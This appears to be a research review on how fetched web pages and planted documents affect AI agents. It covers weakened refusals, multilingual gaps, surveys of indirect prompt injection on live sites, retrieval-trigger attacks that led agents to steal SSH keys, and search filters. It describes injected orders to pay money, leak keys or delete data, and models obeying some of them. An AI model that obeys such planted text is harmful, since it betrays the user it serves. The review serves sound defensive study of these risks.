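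The paper reports a 25% increase in the mean score (from 1.80 to 2.25), not in the share of harmful answers. The increase was statistically reliable in five of the eight models. Gemma-3-12B became very slightly less harmful after reading the warnings. Some of the warning pages may also have contained useful details. When human annotators disagreed with GPT-4 about a page's stance, the page often had a defensive message but still included practical information. Pages with different stances also vary in length, source and vocabulary.

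Replacing the relevant pages with pages on dangerous topics unrelated to the requests removed the increase. The replacements dealt with malware for cash machines, an illegal drug and a security flaw in Linux. With them, the mean score fell to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page.

This is awkward for an expert agent because a page also has to be relevant to be useful. A pharmacist's agent has to read about overdoses to answer a legitimate question about them, and a good search should return pages on the dangers of overdose.

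### Where the harmful details come from

Nawal and colleagues suggest that a relevant page brings up a subject and the model then supplies the harmful details from its training, regardless of the page's stance. They call this topical activation. They tested it on a random sample of 100 requests for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. A warning page raised the score for 26 of the requests to the smaller model and 28 of those to the larger one.

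Most of the harmful material in these answers did not come from the pages. The pages averaged 2.35 for the smaller model and 1.93 for the larger when scored as if they were answers, while the models' actual answers averaged 4.15 and 4.29. About 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not occur in the page. This is weak evidence on its own because a paraphrase also changes the wording, so the researchers also compared the answers with what each model wrote with its refusals disabled and no page. The answers' vocabulary was closer to this unrestricted text than to the page in 11 of 14 cases for the smaller model and 10 of 11 for the larger. These samples are small, but the results fit An and colleagues' observation that models add details from their own training.

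In another test, GPT-4o rewrote the warning pages so that neutral placeholders replaced the words specific to the harmful subject, while the warnings and the sentence structure stayed the same. The researchers then measured the probability that the model would begin its answer with the first word of a refusal:

| What the model had read | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 83% | 92% |
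| The warning page | 18% | 30% |
| The warning page with its subject words replaced | 65% | 81% |
| An off-topic page of the same length | 77% | 79% |

The warning was still there when the refusals returned, so it can't be what suppressed them. The tool call can't be the cause either, because the model also made one to fetch the off-topic page.

This test has two problems. The paper reports using 50 requests per model on which the warning page had raised the score, but it counts only 26 and 28 such requests in the sample they came from. The test also treats openings such as "I'm" and "Unfortunately" as refusals, so it would count an answer that merely reports that the page lacks the information. A model is more likely to give that answer when the page's subject words have been removed.

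The same ambiguity affects the results with off-topic pages. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compares two kinds of refusal. When asked a violent question without any documents, Microsoft's Phi-4 said that the subject was dangerous and offered alternatives. When it also had documents about gardening, it said only that they did not mention the subject. Both answers are harmless, but the second shows no judgment about the request, and the user might get a harmful answer by searching again. Some of the safety that Nawal and colleagues measured with off-topic pages may come from refusals of the second kind.

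Indira Saravanan and Fraser also tested topical activation independently. They wrote harmful questions whose answers are in Wikipedia and gave 346 of them to five open models under four conditions: no documents, documents containing the answer, documents on the same subject without it, and random documents. Every model gave harmful answers most often when the documents contained the answer, so the largest danger in this test was a model passing on an answer from an honest page. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, answered 15.9% of the questions correctly with no documents and 82.9% with the relevant article.

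Documents on the same subject that did not contain the answer had much less effect. They increased harmfulness clearly in Qwen2.5-7B and slightly in Phi-4, while Gemma, Llama and Ministral stayed at about their no-document level or fell below it. The best evidence for topical activation comes from the two Qwen models in the masking test, which belong to the family most prone to it.

The two experiments agree better than this suggests. Nawal and colleagues also found that warning pages had a large effect on Qwen2.5-7B (an increase of 0.93 points), a small one on Phi-4-mini (0.29), and no reliable effect on Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B. Topical activation probably happens, but how much depends heavily on the model.

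### Commercial models and pages they find themselves

Nawal and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on six commercial models, using only the warning pages. The warnings again raised the mean score, but mostly by a small amount. The increase was 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models. Claude's mean with no page was 1.00, the lowest possible score, so even with the warnings it refused almost everything.

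These averages leave out copyright requests, for which warning pages lowered the scores of four of the six models by between 1.75 and 3.38 points. The researchers offer the plausible explanation that the pages were off topic in practice, because they discussed copyright enforcement and not the work that the user wanted. The averages for the open models do include copyright requests, so the two sets of averages are not directly comparable.

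Fetching the page one turn before answering reduced harmfulness in five of the six models, by 0.04 to 0.31 points. The sixth, DeepSeek-V3, gave harmful answers 23.1% of the time when it fetched and answered in the same turn, and 32.7% of the time when it fetched a turn earlier. Developers should test this measure on the model they use before relying on it. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

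The experiment also supplied the address of every page, much as a user might paste a link or a company might choose the documents its assistant works from. It doesn't show what happens when an agent has to decide whether to search, write a query and choose among the results. Such an agent might refuse before reaching a page.

To see how often agents would call the fetch tool without being given an address, the researchers gave eleven models the harmful requests and told them to consult the web. The models called the tool for between 1.4% of requests (o4-mini) and 85.1% (Qwen2.5-3B), with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 26.7%. The test stopped at the tool call, so it didn't measure whether the answers would have been harmful. But Yu and colleagues' agents refused less even though they chose their own searches, so supplying the address can't fully explain the drop in refusals.

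### What the defences achieved

If relevance causes the problem, processing pages in ways that keep them relevant should not help much. Nawal and colleagues tested two common ways of shortening a page. In one, GPT-4o replaced each page with a 400-word factual summary. In the other, a keyword search passed on only the five passages most relevant to the request. They also tried filtering the finished answer with Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

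| Defence | Harmful-answer rate with a fetched page | Harmful-answer rate with no page |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the page (six models) | 46.9% → 38.9% | 22.2% |
| Most relevant passages only (six models) | 46.9% → 45.4% | 22.2% |
| Filter on the answer (eight models) | 46.4% → 5.1% | 24.6% → 3.6% |

Summarizing the pages removed about a third of the increase in harmful answers they caused, and selecting passages removed almost none. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose rate with summaries was slightly lower than with no page.

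The answer filter worked far better, catching roughly nine in ten harmful answers. Nawal and colleagues emphasise that the rate of harmful answers was still 42% higher with a page than without one, but the difference was only 1.5 percentage points. False positives were a larger problem, at 21 to 25% with a fetched page and 7 to 9% without one. Every request in the test was harmful, so these were presumably answers that GPT-4o had rated as harmless. A hospital therefore can't tell from these figures how often the filter would block an answer to an ordinary question about overdoses.

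Filtering the pages before the model reads them was much less effective. Llama Guard flagged 39.4% of the pages that supplied the requested content and 18.8% of the warning pages. The low rate for warning pages is understandable, because most of them are harmless on their own.

The researchers therefore ran Llama Guard on the request and the page together. It flagged 86.1% of 577 harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. Adding the page made the filter worse at catching harmful requests, 97.1% of which it flagged when given the request alone. When the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same page, the filter flagged only 35.0% of the pairs.

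Nawal and colleagues see this as a gap that a user could exploit with an innocent-looking request. They may be right, but the test recorded only the filter's verdicts, not the answers, and a summary of a warning page may be acceptable. For openly harmful requests, the results support a simpler arrangement in which the system checks the request before fetching anything and checks the answer before showing it. A user who hides the purpose of a request would get past the first check more easily.

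### Requests in other languages

A check on requests also has to work in the user's language. In October 2026 the same three researchers published a follow-up, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026). It used 296 of the earlier requests, each with a page that supplied what the request asked for. Ten models received the page's address and decided whether to fetch it, under instructions to consider whether that was appropriate and safe. The researchers varied the language of the request, the page and the answer separately to distinguish their effects.

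The language of the request had the largest effect. On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in six other languages: Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Four commercial models distinguished harmful from harmless requests less well in Igbo than in English. They fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. When these four models received no address, their rate for harmful requests also rose, from 14.9% in English to between 23.9% and 57.9% in the other languages.

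After fetching a page, the commercial models also gave harmful answers more often when the request wasn't in English. The rate was 46.5% for English requests, 67.2% on average for Chinese and Hindi, and 60.7% for the other four languages. A different mix of requests doesn't seem to explain the gap, because among requests for which a model had also fetched the page in English, the rate still rose from 45.2% in English to at least 66.0% in every other language.

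The English figure of 46.5% is hard to compare with the small effects of the warning pages on commercial models. The pages behind the 46.5% figure contained harmful material, the models were mostly different, and the rate covers only requests that a model had not refused before fetching the page. The study had no condition without a page, so it can't show how much of the harm came from retrieval.

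Translating only the page made little difference. The average harmful-answer rate fell by 0.9 percentage points in four small open models and by 3.1 points in the commercial ones. The models mostly kept answering in English, the language of the request. When the researchers required the commercial models to answer in the page's language, the harmful-answer rate rose from 50.3% to 57.4%. Nearly all of this increase came from Chinese and Hindi, where the rate rose by 12.3 points. The 1.4-point rise in Igbo and Swahili could be due to chance.

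After fetching the page, the small open models gave harmful answers to 64.3% of English requests but to only 52.7% of requests in the four languages with the least text on the web. The models often hadn't understood what the user wanted in these four languages, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean they were safer. When the researchers asked them to state the aim of a request in English, the models succeeded for 99.2% of the English requests and for between 10.0% and 48.4% of the requests in each of the four languages.

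Requiring an answer in another language caused similar failures. Nawal and colleagues had another model classify the small models' harmless answers to English requests that required a reply in Igbo or Swahili. Only 17.9% were real refusals, while 79.2% either blamed the language or failed to produce anything usable. No human checked this classification, and no native speakers checked the Igbo and Swahili harmfulness scores. But if the classification is roughly right, a later version of one of these models with better Igbo or Swahili could give harmful answers more often without any change in its safety training.

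## A search of 1.2 billion web addresses for hidden instructions

The pages in Nawal and colleagues' experiments weakened refusals without containing any instructions to the model, but some pages on the live web do contain such instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for these injections among 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named servers, such as www.example.org). They found 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, or about one page in 100,000.

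Most of these pages came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers found more through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. They searched pages and server responses for wording typical of known injections, such as an order to ignore all earlier instructions, and validated the matches before counting them.

The true number of injections must be higher. The search could miss injections in other languages, images, code or unfamiliar wording. Common Crawl holds few pages that require a login, so it leaves out most social media. A site can also recognise AI agents and send the injection only to them, so that Common Crawl receives a harmless page. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound and don't try to estimate how much it leaves out.

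The injections that the search missed probably differ from the ones it found. A thief has more reason to disguise the wording than an annoyed blogger does, so a search for familiar phrases will tend to find the crude cases. The researchers report that 99% of the injections are instructions for the model to abandon its current task, but this finding is almost built into the method, because that is also the most familiar kind of wording to search for.

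### What the injections are for

Two researchers sorted the injections by purpose. An injection could have more than one, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random, repeated or endless text |
| Content protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not reuse this page or train on it |
| Bot detection | 3,096 | 245 | Include a set word in the reply |
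| Override with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend, cite or praise something |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

Much of the disruption looks like site owners defending their own work, though Khodayari and colleagues class it as offensive. About 78% of all the injections are in a site's own content, and only 1.4% come from visitors' contributions. The counts in the table also imply that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 affected hosts, or about four in five, have both disruptive and protective injections. One injection combines the two, with a request for random numbers followed by a declaration that anyone who trains an AI on the site gives up their own intellectual property to the public. The injections are mostly meant for scrapers, programs that collect text in bulk,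 but an agent that fetches the page to answer a question may receive the same text.

Bot detection can also have an honest purpose. For example, one job advert tells any AI writing an application to begin with a phrase that reveals it is an AI. A smaller group of 598 injections, on only 18 hosts, is meant to make agents reveal themselves, for instance by contacting a particular address.

Reputation manipulation matters more for an expert agent, because it can change the substance of an answer. Of these injections, 1,040 are meant to promote a product or some content, 542 to make the model cite the page, 502 to get a favourable review, and 48 to get a job candidate recommended. All 542 citation injections are on two hosts. The number of injections therefore depends heavily on how many pages a few sites have, so the number of hosts is a better guide to how many people are trying this.

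Not all of the 13 attempts at data theft are serious. One is an instruction to email out the model's prompt with a limerick about cheese. Another 157 injections contain the kind of commands that delete files or databases. These could do damage only if the agent had access to a command line or a database.

### Where the text sits

| Place | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51.3% |
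| HTML elements | 4,608 | 29.9% |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13.0% |
| Comments in the code | 675 | 4.4% |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1.4% |

HTTP headers are lines that a server sends before the page, usually with technical details such as the file type. Site owners can add their own fields, and nearly all the header injections use one of two field names addressed to AI systems. Structured data is mostly a machine-readable description of the page for search engines. Comments are notes that programmers leave in the code, and metadata includes the title and the text for link previews.

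About 70% of the injections are in places that browsers don't normally display. To find out whether people could read the rest, the researchers opened the pages in an automated browser in January 2026. Of the 4,608 injections in HTML elements, 2,703 were present but hidden, 236 were visible, and 1,583 were gone. The pages with the other 86 failed to load. Adding the hidden ones to the 70% gives the paper's figure of about 87% that people can't see.

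The 70% figure is more reliable than the 87% figure because the test for invisible text may have counted some text that visitors can see. It counted text as invisible if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text, but people can read text well below that level. It also counted text outside the visible part of the window, which may include text that a visitor would reach by scrolling down. Low contrast and placement outside the window were two of the three most common forms of concealment, with 2,397 and 1,802 cases respectively, although many injections used several forms at once.

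Much of the wording is copied. Khodayari and colleagues grouped injections that shared most of their words, ignoring punctuation and variable details, and got 363 templates. Of these, 54 covered 95% of the injections, and the most common appeared 3,504 times. They recommend that defenders start with the common templates. This would remove most of the nuisance injections but would not stop a thief who writes a new one. Searching for known wording also tends to exaggerate how often wording is repeated.

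Many of the injections had been online for a long time. The researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive:

| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies that already had an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

These figures show how old the surviving injections were. They don't show how long a typical injection lasts, because the researchers started from pages that still had one in October 2025. The browser test suggests that many disappear sooner, since about a third of those in HTML elements had gone by January 2026. (Some of these sites may have sent the automated browser a different page.)

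According to the archive figures, at least 5,672 of some 9,700 pages already had an injection a year earlier, so the number of pages with injections detectable by this method grew by at most about 70% over the year. The growth was smaller if some pages removed their injections during that time.

### Do models obey them?

Khodayari and colleagues then chose 100 differently worded injections at random, and one page for each. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in four representations, for a total of 5,200 runs. They read every output to see whether the model had followed the injection instead of the request for a summary, and whether it had pointed out the injection.

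| Page representation | What the model receives | Obeyed | Failed to answer | Obeyed, leaving out failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words, with the HTML removed | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | The page's code, including tags and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot | A structured description of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | Everything the server sends, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

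The models followed the hidden instructions in 81 runs, or 1.6% of the total. The rate was by far the highest for pages in plain text, the form in which Anthropic's fetch tool delivers them.

The likely reason is that plain text removes the signs that somebody hid the instruction. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, five of them hidden from visitors. Text extractors keep a page's words and ignore its styling, so white text on a white background, a block that the browser was told not to display and text in a one-pixel element all came through as ordinary sentences, as did the visible instruction. The extractors dropped only the instructions in a comment and in an image's description. A visitor would read that the service cost £52 a year, but a model would also receive, a few lines further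 down, an instruction to tell the user that it was free.

A model given the HTML also receives the styling that hides the text, or the markers around a comment. Khodayari and colleagues think these cues make models less likely to follow the hidden instructions. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. Plain text is also much shorter than HTML, so the injection makes up a larger share of the model's input, and a snapshot may leave out some of the hidden text. To separate these explanations, researchers could label the hidden passages in the plain text and check whether the models still follow them.

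The high failure rates make the formats harder to compare. Some HTML pages and raw responses were too long for a model to process, and a model that produces no summary can't follow an injected instruction. Khodayari and colleagues therefore warn against treating the low rates for these two formats as resistance. But leaving out the failed runs raises the rate for HTML only from 1.1% to 1.4%. The correction should perhaps be larger, because the small models had the most trouble with long pages and also followed injected instructions most often. Snapshots caused few failures and had the same 1.1% rate as HTML, so failures can't explain most of the gap between plain text and the other formats.

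The 3.9% probably understates how often models obey injections that reach them. The team used the same 100 pages for every format, and some of the injections were presumably in headers or comments, which plain text leaves out. Some injections also contain instructions that no model can carry out by writing a summary, such as deleting its own training data.

The rate also depended on the model:

| Models | Runs | Obeyed | Failed to answer | Pointed out the injection |
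|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 1,200 | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium (8 to 70 billion) | 2,000 | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large (70 billion or more) | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Commercial, size unknown | 800 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

With plain text, the small models followed the hidden instructions 8.0% of the time and the other groups 2.4% to 3.4%. The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed them five times in 800 runs. A developer is more likely to build a medical agent on a model like these than on the smallest model tested, which has 0.8 billion parameters, so the overall average overstates the risk for such an agent.

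In six cases, a model recognised the injection but still followed it. In one case the model switched to German, and in another it warned about the page but also returned the output specified in the injection. The rest of an answer may therefore still be affected even when it includes a warning.

All these figures come from one easy task. The models had no tools, so the experiment didn't test whether an injection would lead an agent to send an email or spend money. The injections were also mostly static text, not tuned to a particular model, and text written for a specific target can be much more effective. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test at the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text succeeded in every run. He tested a single summarizer without safeguards, so his result shows what a determined attacker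 can achieve against a weak system. Khodayari and colleagues instead measured how ordinary models respond to injections already on the web.

### Google's count and its trend

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes a similar search of Common Crawl. Google's threat intelligence team first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection. Most of the matches were legitimate pages about the subject, so the team used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and people then reviewed the results.

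The team found many pranks, such as a hidden instruction to change the assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, and others wanted the assistant to recommend their business. One site had a hidden instruction meant to lure AI readers to a page that streams endless text. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but they were crude, and one attempted theft was plainly a site owner's experiment. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

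The team repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate it would triple in a year. Google published only the percentage, which could mean a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Without the counts, or the figures for the months in between, nobody outside the company can tell whether this is a trend or an ordinary fluctuation. The increase also can't be compared directly with the limit of 70% a year from the archived pages, because that limit covers every kind of injection and an earlier period.

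Google counted web pages that contained instructions, and its post doesn't report any agent obeying them. Some press coverage went well beyond this evidence. AI News (2026), for example, wrote that public web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents.

### What security companies have seen

Security companies also publish injections they find on live sites. Because these companies sell protection against such attacks and choose which cases to show, their reports are better evidence of which injections exist than of how common they are.

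Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve cases and 22 techniques. It also describes a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, which it first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an automated reviewer to approve the advertisement, including text with invisible characters between the letters, text in several languages, and text that a script assembled only after the page had loaded. A prankster would normally make far less effort. However, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an advertisement checker in actual use.

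Unit 42 rates each injection by the harm it would do if it worked, regardless of how likely it is to work. A single hidden comment that tells the reader to delete its database therefore counts as "critical". In Unit 42's data, 14.2% of the injections were meant to destroy data, while the largest group, 28.6%, were meant only to produce irrelevant output.

Unit 42 classed 37.8% of injections as visible text, whereas Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 visible ones among more than 15,000. The two groups used different data and may also have defined "visible" differently. One of Unit 42's visible examples is in the footer at the end of the page, so a test based on the browser window might have counted it as hidden.

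Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, lists ten more pages that Forcepoint found. One contains instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, another to hand over a secret key, and a third to credit the site's author and mention cows repeatedly in any summary. Sewani gives no example of an agent that obeyed them. Several of the sites share wording, which he takes as a sign of organised tools. He may be right, but people also copy jokes and protest notices from one another, and Khodayari and colleagues report no coordination in their much larger collection.

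The reports also overlap. The $5,000 page is among Unit 42's twelve cases as well, so two companies' warnings partly describe the same site.

The best evidence of an organised attempt to make money comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by Zscaler, another security company. Zscaler found a site that posed as the documentation for a Python package. The attacker had filled it with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help with the package would find it. The attacker also used hidden text and structured data to tell the agent that an error had occurred and that a $3 licence key would fix it, and included a payment link. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten projects, each linked to a similar site. One of those sites, which tries to make agents buy running shoes, is also in Unit 42's list.

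This request is harder to resist than an order to abandon the task, because the payment looks like part of the user's task. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, and tested it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the visible page also asked for the payment, and Zscaler didn't test a version without the hidden text, so the four models may have fallen for an ordinary scam that would also have worked on a hurried programmer. The agent also had no spending limit, and its instructions encouraged it to act independently.

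The cryptocurrency address on the site had received payments, but they were larger than the site asked for. Zscaler suspects that the attacker used the address in earlier scams, so the payments are no evidence that a real agent paid for the fake licence.

A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing models to rank it as the official address. None of the 26 models accepted the fake as genuine when they also had the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when given it alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given the fake page alone. This page, too, visibly imitated a real site, so the hidden text may not have caused these errors. Either way, having one trustworthy source in the context can help an expert agent recognize a false one.

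In a more recent search, researchers at Signals Corps examined 217 million server responses from a 2026 Common Crawl archive and found nearly 8,000 sites with headers addressed to AI systems, according to ilSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*. This count isn't directly comparable with the 1,640 hosts on which Khodayari and colleagues found header injections, because Signals Corps counted any header addressed to AI, and only some of those try to manipulate it. One of Signals Corps' most striking examples came from a research project that sets out bait for agents, so some of what such searches find is other researchers' work.

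TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* covers a different way for instructions to reach an agent. The company Forever Security says it found a file in a customer's downloads folder with instructions for coding agents to install malware and send out session tokens, which can give access to a user's accounts. Researchers reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both of which treat a file with that name as instructions from their user. Forever Security suspects that a website placed the file there through the browser, but it couldn't confirm this. If a website did, an agent could receive a stranger's instructions without fetching the page they came from.

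### A nuisance or an early warning

The averages strongly support calling injections a nuisance. An agent that fetched pages at random and read them as plain text would obey an injection about once in 2.5 million pages, and the result would usually be a ruined summary. Commercial models do even better. None of these reports documents a real agent losing its user's money or data because of an instruction on a web page.

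But agents don't fetch pages at random, and the averages mostly reflect site owners who want scrapers to leave them alone, so they are weak evidence of what criminals will do. A fraudster who wants a pharmacist's agent to recommend a fake supplier could succeed with one page if it appeared in the results for the right drug and the model relied on it. That page might also contain none of the familiar phrases that these searches look for.

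Google expects attacks to grow in number and quality, because agents can now do more that is worth hijacking and attackers can automate their work. Khodayari and colleagues more cautiously describe injections as a source of friction that is not yet a dominant threat. They add that today's low success rates could rise, since most of the injected text is static and has not been adapted to particular agents.

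The numerical argument for a growing threat is weak because it rests largely on a percentage without counts. The argument from the change in method is more convincing. The scam advertisement and the fake licence both involved real effort and an obvious way to profit, and the request for $3 fitted the agent's task. The damage depends on what the agent may do without asking. In Zscaler's sandbox, a rule requiring a person to approve every payment would have given the user a chance to stop all four.

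## How planted pages reach search results and when models believe them

A planted page, such as the fake Python documentation that Zscaler found, can't affect an answer until a search returns it. Its effect then depends on whether the model follows the page's instructions or accepts its claims.

### How a search ranks pages

BM25, a widely used keyword-ranking formula, gives a page a higher score the more often it contains the words of the query. Rare words count for more than common ones, so in the pharmacist's query, "warfarin" would count for much more than "dose". A correction for length stops long pages from ranking higher merely because they contain more words. An attacker can exploit this kind of ranking by repeating the likely query words in the title and first lines of a page.

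Ranking by embedding similarity compares meanings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The search system computes vectors for the query and every document, then returns the documents whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the query's. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A page about "blood thinners" can therefore match a query about warfarin without containing the word. Some systems combine the two methods, and public search engines also consider factors such as links and a site's reputation.

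### Getting an instruction retrieved

Many prompt injection experiments start with the malicious text already in the model's context. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a search would find such a text. The researchers took 11 public collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, chose 100 questions for each, and added one malicious text per question. Without special preparation, the malicious text never appeared in the top five results. A text such as an order to ignore all other information has little to do with the subject of the question, so it ranks below documents about that subject.

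The researchers then divided the text into an attack fragment and a trigger fragment. The attack fragment contains the instruction for the model. The trigger fragment is a short string, ten tokens by default, that moves the embedding of the whole text closer to the question's embedding. An automated search finds this string by scoring many candidates and repeatedly adjusting towards the best ones. The attacker needs ordinary paid access to the embedding model, but not access to its internals or to the other documents in the collection.

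With a trigger of 5 to 10 tokens, the search returned the malicious text almost every time on seven of the 11 collections. Two harder collections needed about 15 tokens to reach a rate that was typically above 80%. Collection size made no visible difference. The attack failed mostly where the honest documents matched the question very closely, so a question about a drug that few people have written about may be easier to exploit than one about aspirin.

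A trigger costs as little as $0.21 to make, but it is made for one question and one embedding model. Triggers made with a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's embedding model, but those made with OpenAI's model worked against other models 74% of the time on average.

Chang and colleagues also planted single emails in a real archive of company mail and asked ten common questions of agents that could search it. In a system of several agents running on GPT-4o, the planted email led to the theft of SSH keys (login credentials for other computers) in up to 80% of runs. A single agent on the same model executed the malicious code in only 2 to 4% of runs. The researchers suspect that the agent that runs the code in the multi-agent system never sees the email and trusts the code because it comes from another agent.

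The attack also worked without the optimised trigger. Copying the user's question in front of the instruction put the email in the top five every time in four of the five GPT-4o tests, and led to theft of the keys in 56% of runs. Copying did much worse in some of the larger retrieval tests, succeeding only about 20% of the time on one hard collection.

These experiments used only embedding similarity to retrieve documents. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that adding keyword matching or using a second model to reorder the results could weaken the attack. The findings therefore apply more directly to a hospital's document store or mailbox than to a public search engine.

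The researchers tried three defences at the retrieval stage, and none held up:

- Paraphrasing rewords the user's question before the search, so that a trigger made for the original wording no longer fits. The retrieval rate fell by less than 10% on most collections, and triggers made for several wordings at once restored it.
- Perplexity filtering rejects text that a language model finds improbable. The malicious texts did stand out at first, but repeating the text within the document made it look more predictable than the honest documents. A check for repetition might catch that version.
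- Token masking hides random tokens in each document in the hope of breaking the trigger. It had a negligible effect, partly because five tokens of a trigger can be enough.

None of these defences looks for the instruction itself, which another filter could still catch after retrieval.

### Removing suspicious pages from the results

A filter can also screen the ranked results before any reach the model. The system in *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives each result a risk score based on its relevance to the query, signs of search manipulation (such as repeated query words or copied text), and wording that resembles an instruction. It drops results that score above a threshold and replaces them with the next in the ranking, until it has ten or reaches the end of the top 100.

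The test used 300 queries about scientific claims and a collection of 5,183 abstracts. Each query had four planted pages. The first repeated the query's terms in its title, and the second began with a summary written for the query. The third was a near copy of a relevant abstract, and the fourth had the query's terms in hidden fields that the search indexes. Each page also contained an instruction.

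| Ranking method | Planted page in the top ten, no filter | With filter | Ranking quality without planted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.660 → 0.658 |
| Keywords and word associations combined | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.461 → 0.459 |
| Word associations (latent semantic analysis) | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.300 → 0.299 |

The filter barely lowered ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top. It wrongly removed only about one legitimate result in 160. The test pages contained instructions that were new to the filter, but all four ways of building a page had been used to develop it. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the filter against attackers who knew about it, or with the modern embedding models that Chang's team attacked.

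The study doesn't show whether the filter reduces successful attacks. In a follow-up with two small models, the filter removed the planted page from the model's context in 83 of 104 cases. But the researchers could not confirm that either model had followed any planted instructions even without the filter, so there were no confirmed successes for the filter to prevent. They also measured the quality of the ranking, but not the quality of answers written from the filtered results.

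Part of the risk score depends on finding text that looks like an instruction. When the researchers used only that part, planted pages still reached the top ten 41.7% of the time. Using only the signs of manipulation cut this to 14.4%, but it reduced ranking quality by 0.11 because honest pages also repeat the words that people search for. A seller's page that simply claims a drug has no interactions contains no instruction to detect, so such a filter would have to rely on those weaker signs.

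### Pages that mislead without giving orders

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who exposed his private key and lost about $2,500 by using code that ChatGPT had taken from a fraudulent GitHub page. It also reports that 4.3% of 8,933 top-ranked results from ordinary searches came from content farms or similarly unreliable sites. When the researchers gave an agent 1,000 health questions with and without search, search changed its yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often in favour of a risky or unverified treatment.

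The researchers wrote 300 test cases for the main experiment, in five equal groups: misinformation, advertising, biased content, harmful advice and prompt injection. Each case had an innocent question and one unreliable page, which the software added to the end of the real results from the first search. The tests covered 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier, in three kinds of agent.

GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe answer 90.5% of the time when the software handed it the search results, 77.8% when it could run its own searches, and 57.4% in a deep research agent, which searches in repeated rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, when running its own searches. Misinformation was generally the most dangerous category and prompt injection the least. GPT-5 never followed an injection when it ran its own searches, but it still gave unsafe answers in the other categories.

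These rates exaggerate the danger of a typical bad page because Dong and colleagues kept only cases that had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B. The comparisons between models and types of agent are more informative than the absolute numbers.

A warning in the prompt about unreliable websites hardly helped. A separate filter roughly halved the failures, although it recognised only 44.2% of the bad pages. The filter was GPT-4.1-mini, one of the models that the pages misled most often. It could recognise some bad pages when that was its only task, but it often used the same kind of page when answering a question. Users would also have trouble noticing the failures. For agents that ran their own searches, an automated judge of how useful the answers seemed gave an average score of 92.2 out of 100 with the bad page and 91.4 without it.

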